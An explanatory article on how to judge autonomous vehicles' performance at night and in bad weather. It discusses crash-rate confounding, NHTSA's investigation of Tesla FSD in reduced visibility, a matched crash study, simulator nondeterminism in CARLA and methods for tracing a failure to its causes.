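Track tests of braking at night repeat a few simple encounters under controlled light. Crash records cover what happens on public roads, but a crash at noon and one at night can differ in road, traffic and speed as well as light.

### Why a crash rate at night does not measure the effect of night

A count of night crashes depends heavily on how much a fleet drives at night. Dividing by exposure, usually the miles driven, turns the count into a rate, but the rate still depends on where those miles were:

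crash rate = sum over road types of [share of miles on that type × crash rate on that type]

A fleet's crash rate can be higher at night even if darkness has no effect on the driving model, because the mix of roads changes. Suppose a fleet has one crash per million miles on motorways and five on city streets, both by day and at night. By day, 80% of its miles are on motorways, so its overall rate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 crashes per million miles. At night, most trips are short city rides and the motorway share falls to 30%, so the rate more than doubles to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 5 = 3.8.

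Other differences can hide a real effect of light or weather. A vehicle that slows down in rain may crash less often per mile even though its cameras work worse. Fewer pedestrians are out at 3 a.m. than at 6 p.m., so a vehicle has fewer chances to hit one. If an operator takes its vehicles off the road during downpours, most of its "rain" miles are driven in drizzle.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats mileage as necessary but not sufficient. It cites *RAVE Checklist*, in which Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues recommend that studies of automated fleets account for geography, road type and operating conditions. The checklist's authors include independent researchers and employees of Waymo and Cruise, whose fleets such studies evaluate.

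### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in reduced visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone and requires human supervision. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA, the US safety regulator, opened an investigation of FSD crashes in reduced visibility, prompted by four reported crashes. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a stage that often precedes a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine incidents, with six more recent ones under review, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). One of the nine was a fatal crash with a pedestrian on 28 November 2023, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

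The alleged defect is in the degradation detector, software that should detect poor camera visibility and alert the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the detector missed common conditions such as glare, or gave no alert until just before impact. In additional crashes the agency found in Tesla's responses, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it.

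TAG24's *Tesla's "self-driving" systems under increased scrutiny as regulator expands probe* reports, citing the regulator, that Tesla says FSD is designed to detect visibility problems and alert the driver. On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also said that "direct photon-counting", a new way of processing camera data, eliminates the degradation caused by glare. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA asks for the tests behind this claim and asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

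Tesla's answers were due on 12 August but do not appear to be public. After another crash on 13 October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still describes the investigation as an engineering analysis. The Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway just before midnight and hit a parked police car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played a part.

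The nine incidents are evidence that the detector can fail on the road, but they are not enough to calculate a failure rate for glare or fog. The 3.2 million figure counts vehicles equipped with FSD, not miles driven with it in poor visibility. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Attentive drivers may also have prevented crashes by taking over, and a crash count would not include those failures.

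Answers to the July letter would not fill all of these gaps, because it requests monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model but not by light or weather. The letter also defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, and notes that wipers and headlights may clear ordinary rain and darkness, so the nine incidents are not a count of FSD's failures at night or in rain. It also requests the distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear, well-lit conditions and in fog, smoke and glare, which would be closer to a matched comparison.

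### A matched study of crashes

*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared crashes of automated vehicles in California with crashes of human drivers. The full dataset had 2,100 crashes of vehicles with some automation and about 35,000 crashes of human-driven vehicles. The matched analysis used 548 crashes of vehicles with an automated driving system, which is designed to do all the driving under specified conditions, and excluded driver-assistance systems such as FSD.

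The researchers matched each of the 548 automated crashes with five human crashes at the same location, on the same type of road, and at a similar time of day and day of the week. Where a junction or city street had too few human crashes, they searched similar places within five miles. They estimated which characteristics distinguished the automated crashes from the human ones within each group of six.

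The table compares the matched results with the unmatched shares in Abdel-Aty and Ding's supplement. The third column of figures is calculated from these shares. An odds ratio above 1 means the condition was more common among the automated crashes.

| Condition | Share of automated crashes | Share of all human crashes | Unmatched odds ratio | Matched odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn or dusk | 2.55% | 4.89% | 0.51 | 5.25 |
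| Rain | 2.92% | 5.19% | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Turning | 10.77% | 10.49% | 1.03 | 1.99 |

The dawn and dusk result is the best known, and it points in opposite directions in the two columns. Only about 14 of the 548 automated crashes happened at dawn or dusk, and the 95% interval for the matched ratio runs from 2.55 to 10.79. Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that the sensors adapt poorly to changing light and that shadows and reflections interfere with them. Full darkness is not among the 11 characteristics with a significant effect in their model, although about 118 of the automated crashes happened in the dark on lit streets.

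### What the odds ratio of 5.25 means

Gizmodo's *Maybe We Should Pump the Brakes* presents the result as an accident rate 5.25 times higher for automated vehicles at dawn and dusk. The study's abstract invites this reading, but the comparison group consists of human crashes, not of trips without a crash. Leaving aside the model's adjustments for other characteristics, the odds ratio is

odds ratio = (D₁ / D₂) × (E₁ / E₂)

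D is the crash rate per mile at dawn or dusk divided by the rate in other light, and E is the miles driven at dawn or dusk divided by the miles driven in other light. Subscript 1 means automated vehicles and subscript 2 means human drivers. If dawn or dusk raises the crash rate by the same factor for both, but E₁ is twice E₂, the odds ratio is 2.

Even if the mileage patterns were identical, automated vehicles could have a ratio of 5.25 and still crash less often than people at dusk. If their crash rate in other light were a tenth of the human rate, their rate at dusk would be 0.1 × 5.25, or about half the human rate.

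Matching crashes by time of day removes some differences in exposure, but much of the variation in light among the matched crashes then comes from the season. At 6 p.m. it can be light in June, dusk in March and dark in December. The study does not list the month among its matching criteria. A fleet that expanded in early spring would have more of its 6 p.m. crashes at dusk because of the season alone.

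The data raise further doubts:

- The study does not say that it excluded crashes in which a person was driving the automated vehicle. In the wider data, a person was driving in 72% of the 67 rear-end crashes in which such a vehicle hit the one ahead.
- The model adjusts for the type and severity of the crash. Light can affect both, so the adjustment may distort the estimate for dawn and dusk.
- The two groups of crashes come from different reporting systems. With only 14 crashes at dawn or dusk, a few differences in how people label the light could change the result considerably.

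Luis Ignacio Hojas of the Polytechnic University of Madrid criticizes the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study compares safety of autonomous vehicles versus human-driven vehicles* (2024) for not describing the driving systems or what went wrong in each crash. Without those details, the study offers little help with specific technical problems.

The rain result needs the same caution. Abdel-Aty and Ding attribute it to radar and the combination of several sensors, but operators that drove less in rain would also have fewer crashes in rain. The researchers estimated exposure from annual average daily traffic counts, which cannot separate wet hours from dry ones.

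### Adjusting the benchmark for place

Other studies directly compare a fleet's crash rate with that of human drivers in the same places. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) summarises a 2026 study by Teoh and colleagues, which found that Waymo's driverless vehicles had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (Axios, 2026) reports that an IIHS study of four cities found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile.

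Such a benchmark shows whether the vehicles crash less often overall than human drivers, which the case-control study cannot. It does not show whether darkness reduces their advantage. If 80% of the crashes expected from human drivers on the same miles would happen by day, a 75% reduction by day and only a 40% reduction at night would average out to 68%, the same overall figure as a 68% reduction in both. Distinguishing the two cases requires crash and mileage data separated by light conditions.

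Jang's study compares the mix of crash types, so it does not need mileage. It uses reports that companies must file with the US regulator, and checks the results while holding lighting, speed and the presence of a junction constant. The share of crashes in which a vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as high for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. Abdel-Aty and Ding found turning more common among automated crashes, but Jang points out that the two studies address different questions. Holding lighting constant removes its influence from the comparison, so the result cannot show how darkness affects a driving model.

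The reports can mislead comparisons between conditions in other ways. In 791 of Jang's 2,450 incidents, only the automated vehicle was towed, while the other party's vehicle was towed in 159. Jang attributes this to operators recovering vehicles that cannot resume driving by themselves, whatever the damage. If they do this more often in bad weather, counting crashes with a tow will make that weather look more dangerous. Jang also used a language model to extract details from the written reports. It labeled the lighting correctly in 86% of the cases that could be checked, and an error rate of 14% is high for a condition as rare as dusk.

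The study's quasi-induced exposure method could help compare day with night. It treats the vehicles that others run into as a rough sample of the traffic, so researchers do not need to know the miles driven. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit them from behind, a ratio of 0.121, compared with 1 for human drivers. Calculating the ratio separately for day and night would show whether driverless vehicles run into others relatively more often in the dark. But human drivers behind them also see less at night and may hit them more often, which would lower the night ratio and hide a problem. The 95% interval for the combined ratio is already wide, from 0.05 to 0.23, so splitting the data would make the estimates very imprecise.

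### What operators restrict

Operators decide when their vehicles drive, and those decisions affect what the records can contain. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes four steps for extending its service to snow:

1. Engineers study the range of winter conditions, using tens of thousands of miles of driving in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula.
2. They design one system for all cities, with heated, self-cleaning sensors and software that distinguishes snow, slush and ice from normal road.
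3. They validate it on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation.
4. The company expands the service, with guidelines on when vehicles may operate in local conditions.

The account includes no failure rates, weather limits or comparison of the same scene with and without snow. According to the same account, the vehicle changes its speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less grip. Waymo's crash rate in snow would therefore depend on the slippery road, the more cautious driving and the company's choice of which snowy days to drive.

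Tesla limits the hours its robotaxis run in Austin. The service started in June 2025 with rides from 6 a.m. to midnight, and Tesla later moved the closing time to 10 p.m. On 3 October 2026 Elon Musk, its chief executive, announced an extension to 11 p.m. In *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*, Potter quotes his explanation that the main remaining problem is avoiding pets that are hard to see in the dark, such as grey kittens on grey tarmac.

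This suggests that Tesla considers small, low-contrast animals a risk at night, but it doesn't show how often the system misses them. Even with an 11 p.m. limit, the vehicles can still drive in the dark. In early October the sun sets in Austin shortly after 7 p.m., which leaves almost four hours of driving after sunset. A comparison of their day and night crashes would cover only the evening part of the night and leave out the early morning, when the streets are emptier.

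### Choosing between records and matched tests

Only records from real roads can show how often a fleet meets a particular danger, how many people its crashes injure, and whether supervising drivers take over in time. They can also reveal conditions that testers did not think to include. Researchers need a matched test to measure how much of a difference in performance comes from the light or weather itself, and to compare two models under a condition that one operator avoids.

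Some questions, such as how many collisions darkness adds each year, require both fleet records and simulation. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles a year at night and its logs record one pedestrian crossing an unlit street every 1,000 miles, or 10,000 encounters a year. If matched simulations of these encounters end in a collision once in 20,000 runs by day and once in 5,000 at night, darkness adds about 1.5 collisions a year (2 instead of 0.5). Crash records alone might take many years to show so small a difference, and simulation can't produce the estimate without the encounter count from the logs. The estimate also depends on how closely the simulated pedestrians, streets and sensor data resemble the real ones.

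Records can also supply the scenes for matched tests. The regulator has asked Tesla for video, vehicle data and the planned path for each FSD crash. With enough detail, engineers could rebuild a crash that happened in glare and run it again without the glare. If the car repeatedly stopped in time, that would be much stronger evidence than the crash report alone that glare contributed.

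## Why a failure is hard to trace to one factor

Engineers who rebuild a night-time crash in a simulator can run it again in daylight. If the vehicle then stops in time, the result suggests that darkness caused the crash but doesn't prove it, because the daylight run may have gone well by chance and switching from night to day changes more than the clarity of the camera image.

### Repeated runs that end differently

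Suppose a model fails a route 20% of the time, regardless of the light. If a tester runs the route once by day and once at night, there is a 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% chance that the model passes by day and fails at night, and a 16% chance of the reverse. Across 200 such routes, about 32 would seem to fail because of darkness and about 32 would seem to improve at night. The two groups cancel out in the average, so the estimated effect of night stays close to zero. But a tester who picks out the 32 routes that failed only at night and tries to explain what darkness did there would be looking for a cause of differences that arose by chance.

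In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin drove each of the 220 Bench2Drive routes ten times in CARLA, with TransFuser++ and identical settings, to measure how common unstable routes are. The infractions differed between runs on 96 routes (43.6%), and 46 of these had three or more different results. Not all of the 96 switched between pass and fail, because a route with one collision in some runs and two in others also counts. In the MetaDrive simulator, with a simpler driving model and no pedestrians, results varied in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios.

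The noise in CARLA affected some infractions much more than others. Across the 96 unstable routes, the number of vehicle collisions had an average standard deviation of 0.32 between runs, compared with 0.01 for pedestrian collisions. A test with a crossing pedestrian may therefore be more repeatable than one with a car cutting in, although many of the routes probably had no pedestrian to hit.

*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) tested five combinations of simulator and driving system. Between 1% and 74% of tests switched between pass and fail when repeated, depending on the combination and the safety requirement. A set-up that only checked lane keeping was the most stable. TransFuser, the forerunner of TransFuser++, gave less consistent results than Pylot, a modular system. Even Pylot hit a bicycle in one run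 but not in another from the same starting point.

Some of this noise comes from the simulator's software. CARLA runs on Unreal Engine, a game engine designed more for smooth graphics than for exact repetition, which can run parallel tasks in a different order each time. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) repeated six simple encounters in CARLA 1,000 times each while varying the load on the computer. The vehicles followed fixed waypoints, so no learned driving model added to the variation.

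| Encounter | Largest spread, all runs | Largest spread, restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two vehicles collide | 31 cm | 1.0 cm |
| Two vehicles and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Vehicle hits a pedestrian | 59 cm | almost zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | almost zero | almost zero |

The spread is the standard deviation of a road user's position at the worst moment. The restricted column leaves out everything after a collision and all runs that used more than about 75% of the computer's capacity. With these restrictions, every encounter stayed within the 1-centimetre tolerance that Chance and colleagues set.

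Rendering rain, puddles and dozens of lamps may take more computing power than rendering a clear noon, so the bad-weather runs could be noisier. Infractions after the first collision are weak evidence about the weather, but the driving score still counts them. The older version of that score also magnifies small differences. In an example from Jia and colleagues, three drives each cover 90% of a route but run zero, one and two red lights, and they score 90, 63 and 44.

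A tester who repeats a run too few times can miss rare deviations. In a preliminary test by Chance and colleagues, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and the other three deviated by about 10 centimetres or more. At that rate, a tester who made 100 runs would have a 74% chance of seeing no such deviation.

Repetition is still the main remedy. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking at least 30 scenarios ten times each before the main experiment, which takes 25 hours at five minutes per run. The number of repeats needed for a single route follows from a short calculation. If a route has the same failure rate p in both conditions, the chance that it passes k times out of k by day and fails k times out of k at night is

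(1 − p)ᵏ × pᵏ, which is at most 0.25ᵏ

If the time of day has no effect, the chance that a model passes every daytime run and fails every night run on a route is at most 1.6% with three runs per condition and 0.1% with five. Across 200 routes, chance could produce about three such patterns with three runs each, but probably none with five. Mixed results need more runs. For example, two failures out of ten by day and six out of ten at night give a p-value of 0.17 in Fisher's exact test, which compares two sets of unpaired runs.

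The tester has to repeat both conditions equally often. If a route has a 20% failure rate both day and night, a tester who runs it once by day and ten times by night, and counts any failed run as a failure, has a 20% chance of recording a failure by day and an 89% chance by night. Amini and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict from a single run which tests are unstable, so that testers can concentrate their repeats on those. The F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, were between 82% and 96% in three set-ups. The researchers left out TransFuser, an end-to-end model, because it needed too much computing power, so the result may not hold for models of that kind.

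### One setting, several changes

A repeatable difference between a model's behaviour by day and by night can still have several causes. Night adds grain and blur to the image, makes other vehicles appear as pairs of bright dots, and shifts the colours under street lamps. A model might miss a pedestrian because of the grain, or brake for a reflection of the car's own headlamps.

In a simulator, the tester can make these changes in stages, for example by darkening the scene, then adding camera grain and blur, then the headlamps, then the lights of other vehicles. As with the Shapley split, the share of the failure assigned to each stage depends on the order. Some intermediate images could not come from a real camera, such as a dark street without grain, and a model may fail on them simply because they are strange. Tests with real vehicles allow fewer stages, but IIHS separated headlamp strength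 from darkness by testing the same cars with low and high beams.

Rain changes both the image and the road's grip. CARLA has a separate friction setting, so testers can combine clear or rainy images with a dry or slippery road. The two mismatched combinations, clear images on a slippery road and rainy images on a dry one, can give misleading results if the model has learned to slow down when the road looks wet. Such a model might pass with rainy images on a slippery road but crash with clear images on the same road, because nothing in the image prompts it to slow down. Removing the rain from the image would then make the result worse, even if the rain had also made a pedestrian harder to see.

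The tester can also limit a change to one part of the scene. The lidar software that Lambertenghi and colleagues built for their street tests can restrict added noise to points on other road users, which it locates in the unaltered scan. If noise on a pedestrian alone causes the failure, the model has probably stopped detecting the pedestrian. If noise on the background causes it, the model may have stopped detecting the edge of the road.

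### When the two runs stop being the same scene

In a closed-loop test, the scene is identical across runs only at the start. If the ego vehicle approaches a junction more slowly at night and arrives a second later, it may meet a red light, wait, and then turn through different traffic. If it then hits a pedestrian, darkness caused the collision in the sense that it would not have happened by day, but the model may have detected pedestrians equally well in both runs.

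Noise alone can produce the same kind of divergence. Osikowicz and colleagues describe two runs of a motorway route with identical settings. In one, the car in the next lane accelerated past the ego vehicle and cut in, causing a severe collision, and the ego vehicle failed the route. In the other, that car was still behind when it changed lanes. The collision was milder, and the ego vehicle finished the route. If one of these runs had been at night, darkness would have been an obvious but wrong explanation.

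All 220 CARLA routes diverged to some extent. The researchers compared the sensor data and the model's commands step by step, then multiplied the similarities together. The product fell below 10% within 12 seconds, but that period contains about 480 values, so even an average match of 99.5% per value would bring the product that low. On 217 routes the divergence began in the first three observations, so it probably arises when CARLA sets up the scenario. Fixing the set-up could make many runs much more repeatable.

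One way to keep the traffic the same is to replay it. For example, *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) reconstructs crashes in which the other vehicle follows a predetermined path. The alternative is to use reactive agents, which brake or give way in response to the ego vehicle.

Both reactive and replayed traffic can distort the result. If the ego vehicle turns too late at night, a reactive oncoming driver may brake and avoid a collision, hiding the model's mistake, while a replayed driver carries on and hits it. But a replayed car can also run into an ego vehicle that sensibly slows down, as in *DriveE2E*. Tests with replayed traffic measure how the light affects the ego vehicle's driving when everyone else behaves the same, while tests with reactive traffic measure the full effect, including how others respond.

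Running the test both with and without reactive agents helps show whether the other drivers' responses contributed to a collision. A collision that occurs in both versions does not depend on those responses. If a collision occurs only with reactive agents, their changed behaviour probably contributed.

A tester can also give the two runs less time to diverge. The simulator steers the ego vehicle along its daytime path while feeding the model the night images, then hands over control two seconds before the conflict with the pedestrian. Both runs have the same speed and position at handover, so any later difference comes from what the model has seen. But the model might never have chosen that path at night.

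A tester can compare a daytime run with a night run and look for the first moment when the steering or braking differs. Repeated daytime runs also differ from one another, so a day-night difference suggests that the light was the cause only if it is larger than the usual difference between daytime runs at the same moment.

### Hard to see, or rare in training

A model may fail at night because the image contains too little information, or because its training data included few night images. Better headlamps or another sensor would help with the first problem, and more night images in training would help with the second.

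Retraining can help separate failures caused by gaps in training from failures caused by missing information in the images. In the street tests by Lambertenghi and colleagues, retraining on altered images was enough for the steering network to cope with real glare, mud and rain. The retrained network used the same kind of camera, so the images must still have contained enough information to steer by. If retraining had made no difference and people had also been unable to find the road in the images, missing information would have been the better explanation.

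Mallak and Maalouf provide a less clear case. They trained one BLIP-2 model on rural days and another on rural days and nights, all in dry summer conditions with cars. These are the success rates:

| Test condition | Trained on days | Trained on days and nights |
|---|---|---|
| City, dry day, cars | 60.6% | 70.1% |
| City, rainy day, cars | 80.7% | 78.7% |
| City, dry night, cars | 84.8% | 89.2% |
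| Countryside, dry night, animals | 86.2% | 80.8% |

The largest gain came on dry days in the city, and the result for rural nights with animals got worse. If unfamiliarity with darkness had been the main problem, the night results should have improved most. With 100 episodes per condition, each difference has a standard error of about 5 to 7 points if the episodes are not paired, so chance could explain all four differences. A cleaner experiment would train a third model with the same amount of extra daytime data, because more data of any kind can help.

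Adding night recordings does not always teach a model the behavior it lacks. In Zimmerlin and colleagues' left-turn example, thousands more night drives by the program that TransFuser++ imitated would still contain no example of braking late for a pedestrian who suddenly appears. The training data would have to come from a driver program that reacts only to what the camera can show.

### Faults in the images and the simulator

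Sometimes the simulator or generator causes the failure. A simulated street may be darker than any real one, or its fog may flicker. For re-rendered recordings, the placebo re-render, which reproduces the original recording, measures how much the generator disturbs the model. A graphics simulator has no recording to reproduce, but the tester can make a change that should not matter, such as turning a high sun by a few degrees or moving the clouds. If this lowers the success rate as much as light fog does, the model is sensitive to small changes of any kind, and the drop in fog is weak evidence of a problem with fog in particular.

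Another way to check whether the simulator contributed to a failure is to test the model in a second simulator or on real photographs. Suppose a pedestrian detector finds people at 40 metres in real night photographs lit by low beams, but only at 15 metres in simulated ones with the same headlamps and clothing. The simulated night is probably too dark or lacks some detail that the detector relies on.

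Some faults affect the score directly. Jia and colleagues gave zero to routes on which a model's behaviour made CARLA crash, so a zero in heavy rain may not mean that the model drove dangerously. Osikowicz and colleagues mention a known problem with collision detection in CARLA 0.9.15, the version they used. Amini and colleagues show a run in which a car suddenly became unstable, left the road, crossed a car park and hit a building, although it drove normally in another run with the same settings. Watching the video of a failed run takes a minute and can reveal such faults before anyone looks for an effect of the weather.

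### Several causes of one collision

Lawyers use the but-for test to decide whether something caused harm, by asking whether the harm would have happened without it. A tester can apply the same test in a simulator by resetting one factor and running the scene again.

This example uses the braking formula from the beginning. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h needs 12.3 metres to stop on a dry road and 19.7 metres on a wet one. Rain in the image delays the model's braking by half a second, or about 7 metres. If the image is clear, the model starts to brake 25 metres before the pedestrian in case A and 18 metres before in case B, where a parked van hides the pedestrian for longer. The table shows the distance left when the vehicle stops, with a negative number for a collision.

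| Image | Road | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Dry | 12.7 m | 5.7 m |
| Clear | Wet | 5.3 m | −1.7 m |
| Rainy | Dry | 5.7 m | −1.3 m |
| Rainy | Wet | −1.7 m | −8.7 m |

In case A, resetting either the image or the grip prevents the collision, so both pass the but-for test and neither can be singled out as the real cause. In case B, the vehicle stops safely only when both are reset, so a tester who changes one factor at a time would wrongly conclude that neither factor mattered.

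*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) defines two kinds of explanation that cover both cases. A sufficient explanation is a smallest set of elements that produces the failure when everything else is absent. A necessary explanation is a smallest set whose removal prevents the failure. In case A, the rainy image and the wet road are sufficient only together, so removing either one prevents the crash. In case B, each is sufficient by itself, so both must be removed to prevent the crash.

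In one example, a simulated car drives on a track with obstacles. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce a crash, but removing obstacle 3 does not prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it. Engineers therefore need a sufficient explanation to recreate a failure for debugging, but a necessary one to prevent it.

These definitions need care when applied to weather. An obstacle is either present or absent, but a tester who resets night must choose between noon, dusk and an overcast afternoon, and the answer may depend on the choice. Yaacov and colleagues count a failure as avoided if the car no longer fails in the same way, so a run that avoids the pedestrian but hits a wall would qualify. They also assume that the same environment always produces the same result, which is not true of CARLA.

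When results vary randomly between runs, the but-for test gives a probability. Suppose a scene ends in a collision in 90 of 100 rainy-night runs and 40 of 100 dry-night runs, and imagine pairing each rainy run with a dry run that has the same random draw. At most 40 of the 90 rainy collisions can also occur in the dry, so at least 50 of them (56%) depend on the rain. Only 60 dry runs end without a collision, so at most 60 of the 90 (67%) can depend on it. The chance that a randomly chosen rainy-night collision would not have happened without rain is therefore between 56% and 67%. More runs would make the two collision rates more precise, but reducing this range to a single value would require rainy and dry runs that share their random draws.

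### One failed run, step by step

Suppose a model hits the pedestrian at 30 km/h while turning left on a rainy night. The engineers have the scene in a simulator and have watched the video to rule out an obvious fault. They could then take the following steps, for which the results are invented as an illustration.

1. **Repeat the run.** They drive the turn ten times on a rainy night and ten times on a clear day. The vehicle hits the pedestrian nine times on the rainy night and once by day, a difference that chance would produce about once in 1,000 experiments (p = 0.001). If the counts had been nine and seven, the turn would be difficult in any conditions, and the weather would be the wrong place to start.

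2. **Reset one factor at a time.** With daylight and rain, there are three collisions in ten runs. With darkness and a dry road, there are seven. Darkness therefore seems to matter more than rain. If both numbers had stayed near nine, the next step would be to look for a case like B above, using the clear-day runs to confirm that resetting both factors helps.

3. **Replay the clear-day path open-loop.** The engineers move the camera along the path from a successful daytime run, render the images for a rainy night, and record when the model asks for the brakes. By day it does so 12 metres before the pedestrian, and on the rainy night only 3 metres before. The vehicle was in the same place both times, so the delay comes from the images. If the model had braked at the same point in both, the collision would more likely come from grip or from small differences that build up in the closed loop.

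4. **Replace perception with the true object positions.** In a modular system, the simulator can send the pedestrian's position straight to the planner. If the collisions fall to one in ten, the planner can handle the turn and the problem lies in perception. If they stay at nine, the cause is in planning, control or grip. The simulator should send only the positions of objects in the camera's line of sight, because a planner with information about pedestrians behind parked vans has an unfair advantage.

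5. **Fix the grip.** The engineers keep the rainy-night images but give the tyres dry-road friction. There are still eight collisions. This fits the third step, because a vehicle at 30 km/h needs 4.4 metres to stop on a dry road and 7.1 on a wet one, and the model left only 3. Had it braked 6 metres before the pedestrian, dry grip would have prevented the crash.

An end-to-end model has no point at which engineers can insert the true positions of the objects around the car. They can give those positions to a separate planner and have it drive the same turn, but if the planner succeeds, they learn only that the turn is possible. They still don't know where the end-to-end model went wrong. A better substitute is to brighten only the pedestrian in the night scene. If the model then brakes in time, it had probably failed to detect the pedestrian in the dark.

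The engineers could conclude from these results that darkness delays this model's response to a pedestrian in this turn, and that poor grip is not the main reason for the collision. They could not yet tell whether the pedestrian was too dark to detect or the model had been trained on too few such scenes. To find out, they would need to retrain the model or run a detector trained on night images on the same frames. At five minutes per run, the six sets of ten runs take about five hours, so this procedure is better suited to a few important failures than to every failed route in a benchmark.

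### Published diagnosis methods

Conventional debugging tools often compare the code that runs in failed and successful tests. This works poorly for driving systems, according to *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), because most modules run in every scenario. Small errors in an early module may also become visible only much later in the processing chain, as when a missed pedestrian first appears in the log as hard braking. In an end-to-end network, the whole network runs on every frame, so a list of what ran is even less informative.

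ROCAS comes closest to the procedure above. It reruns an accident many times, changing both the software and physical parameters to narrow down the cause. Another tool, DiaVio, diagnoses safety violations found in simulation tests. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) points out that both need a scenario that engineers can replay in a simulator, which they often lack after an incident on the road.

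The method in that paper is for heavy vehicles and uses only the recording of an incident. Several AI agents study the recording and produce a ranked list of possible causes. The paper tests the method on past software bugs, using the version of the code just before each fix, so the correct cause is known. This is a sound test for bugs, but a weather failure may have no faulty line of code to find. A recording of a rainy night also cannot show what the vehicle would have done on a dry one, so the list can suggest which factor to reset, but the scene still has to be rerun.

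Many driving networks assign attention weights to the objects around them, and engineers may read a high weight as a sign that an object influenced the decision. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) tests this by rerunning a CARLA scene with one object removed at a time, leaving the rest unchanged, and measuring how the driving changes. As the title indicates, the researchers dispute that attention shows which objects have a causal effect. Their planner, PlanT 2.0, receives object positions instead of images, so the experiment cannot show how light or rain affects perception. Removing only single objects would also miss a case in which either of two parked cars is enough to cause the same failure.

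Yaacov and colleagues search for such combinations. They tested their method in two driving simulators, one simple and one more realistic, and report that it prevented failures more often and took less computing time than earlier methods that look for a similar scene without a failure. They use an approximation because the number of combinations doubles with every added obstacle and passes a million at twenty. Weather tests usually involve far fewer factors. If darkness, rain in the image, fog and reduced grip are each present or absent, there are only 16 combinations, and running each one ten times takes about 13 hours at five minutes per run. Engineers studying a single important crash can therefore test every combination without the approximation.
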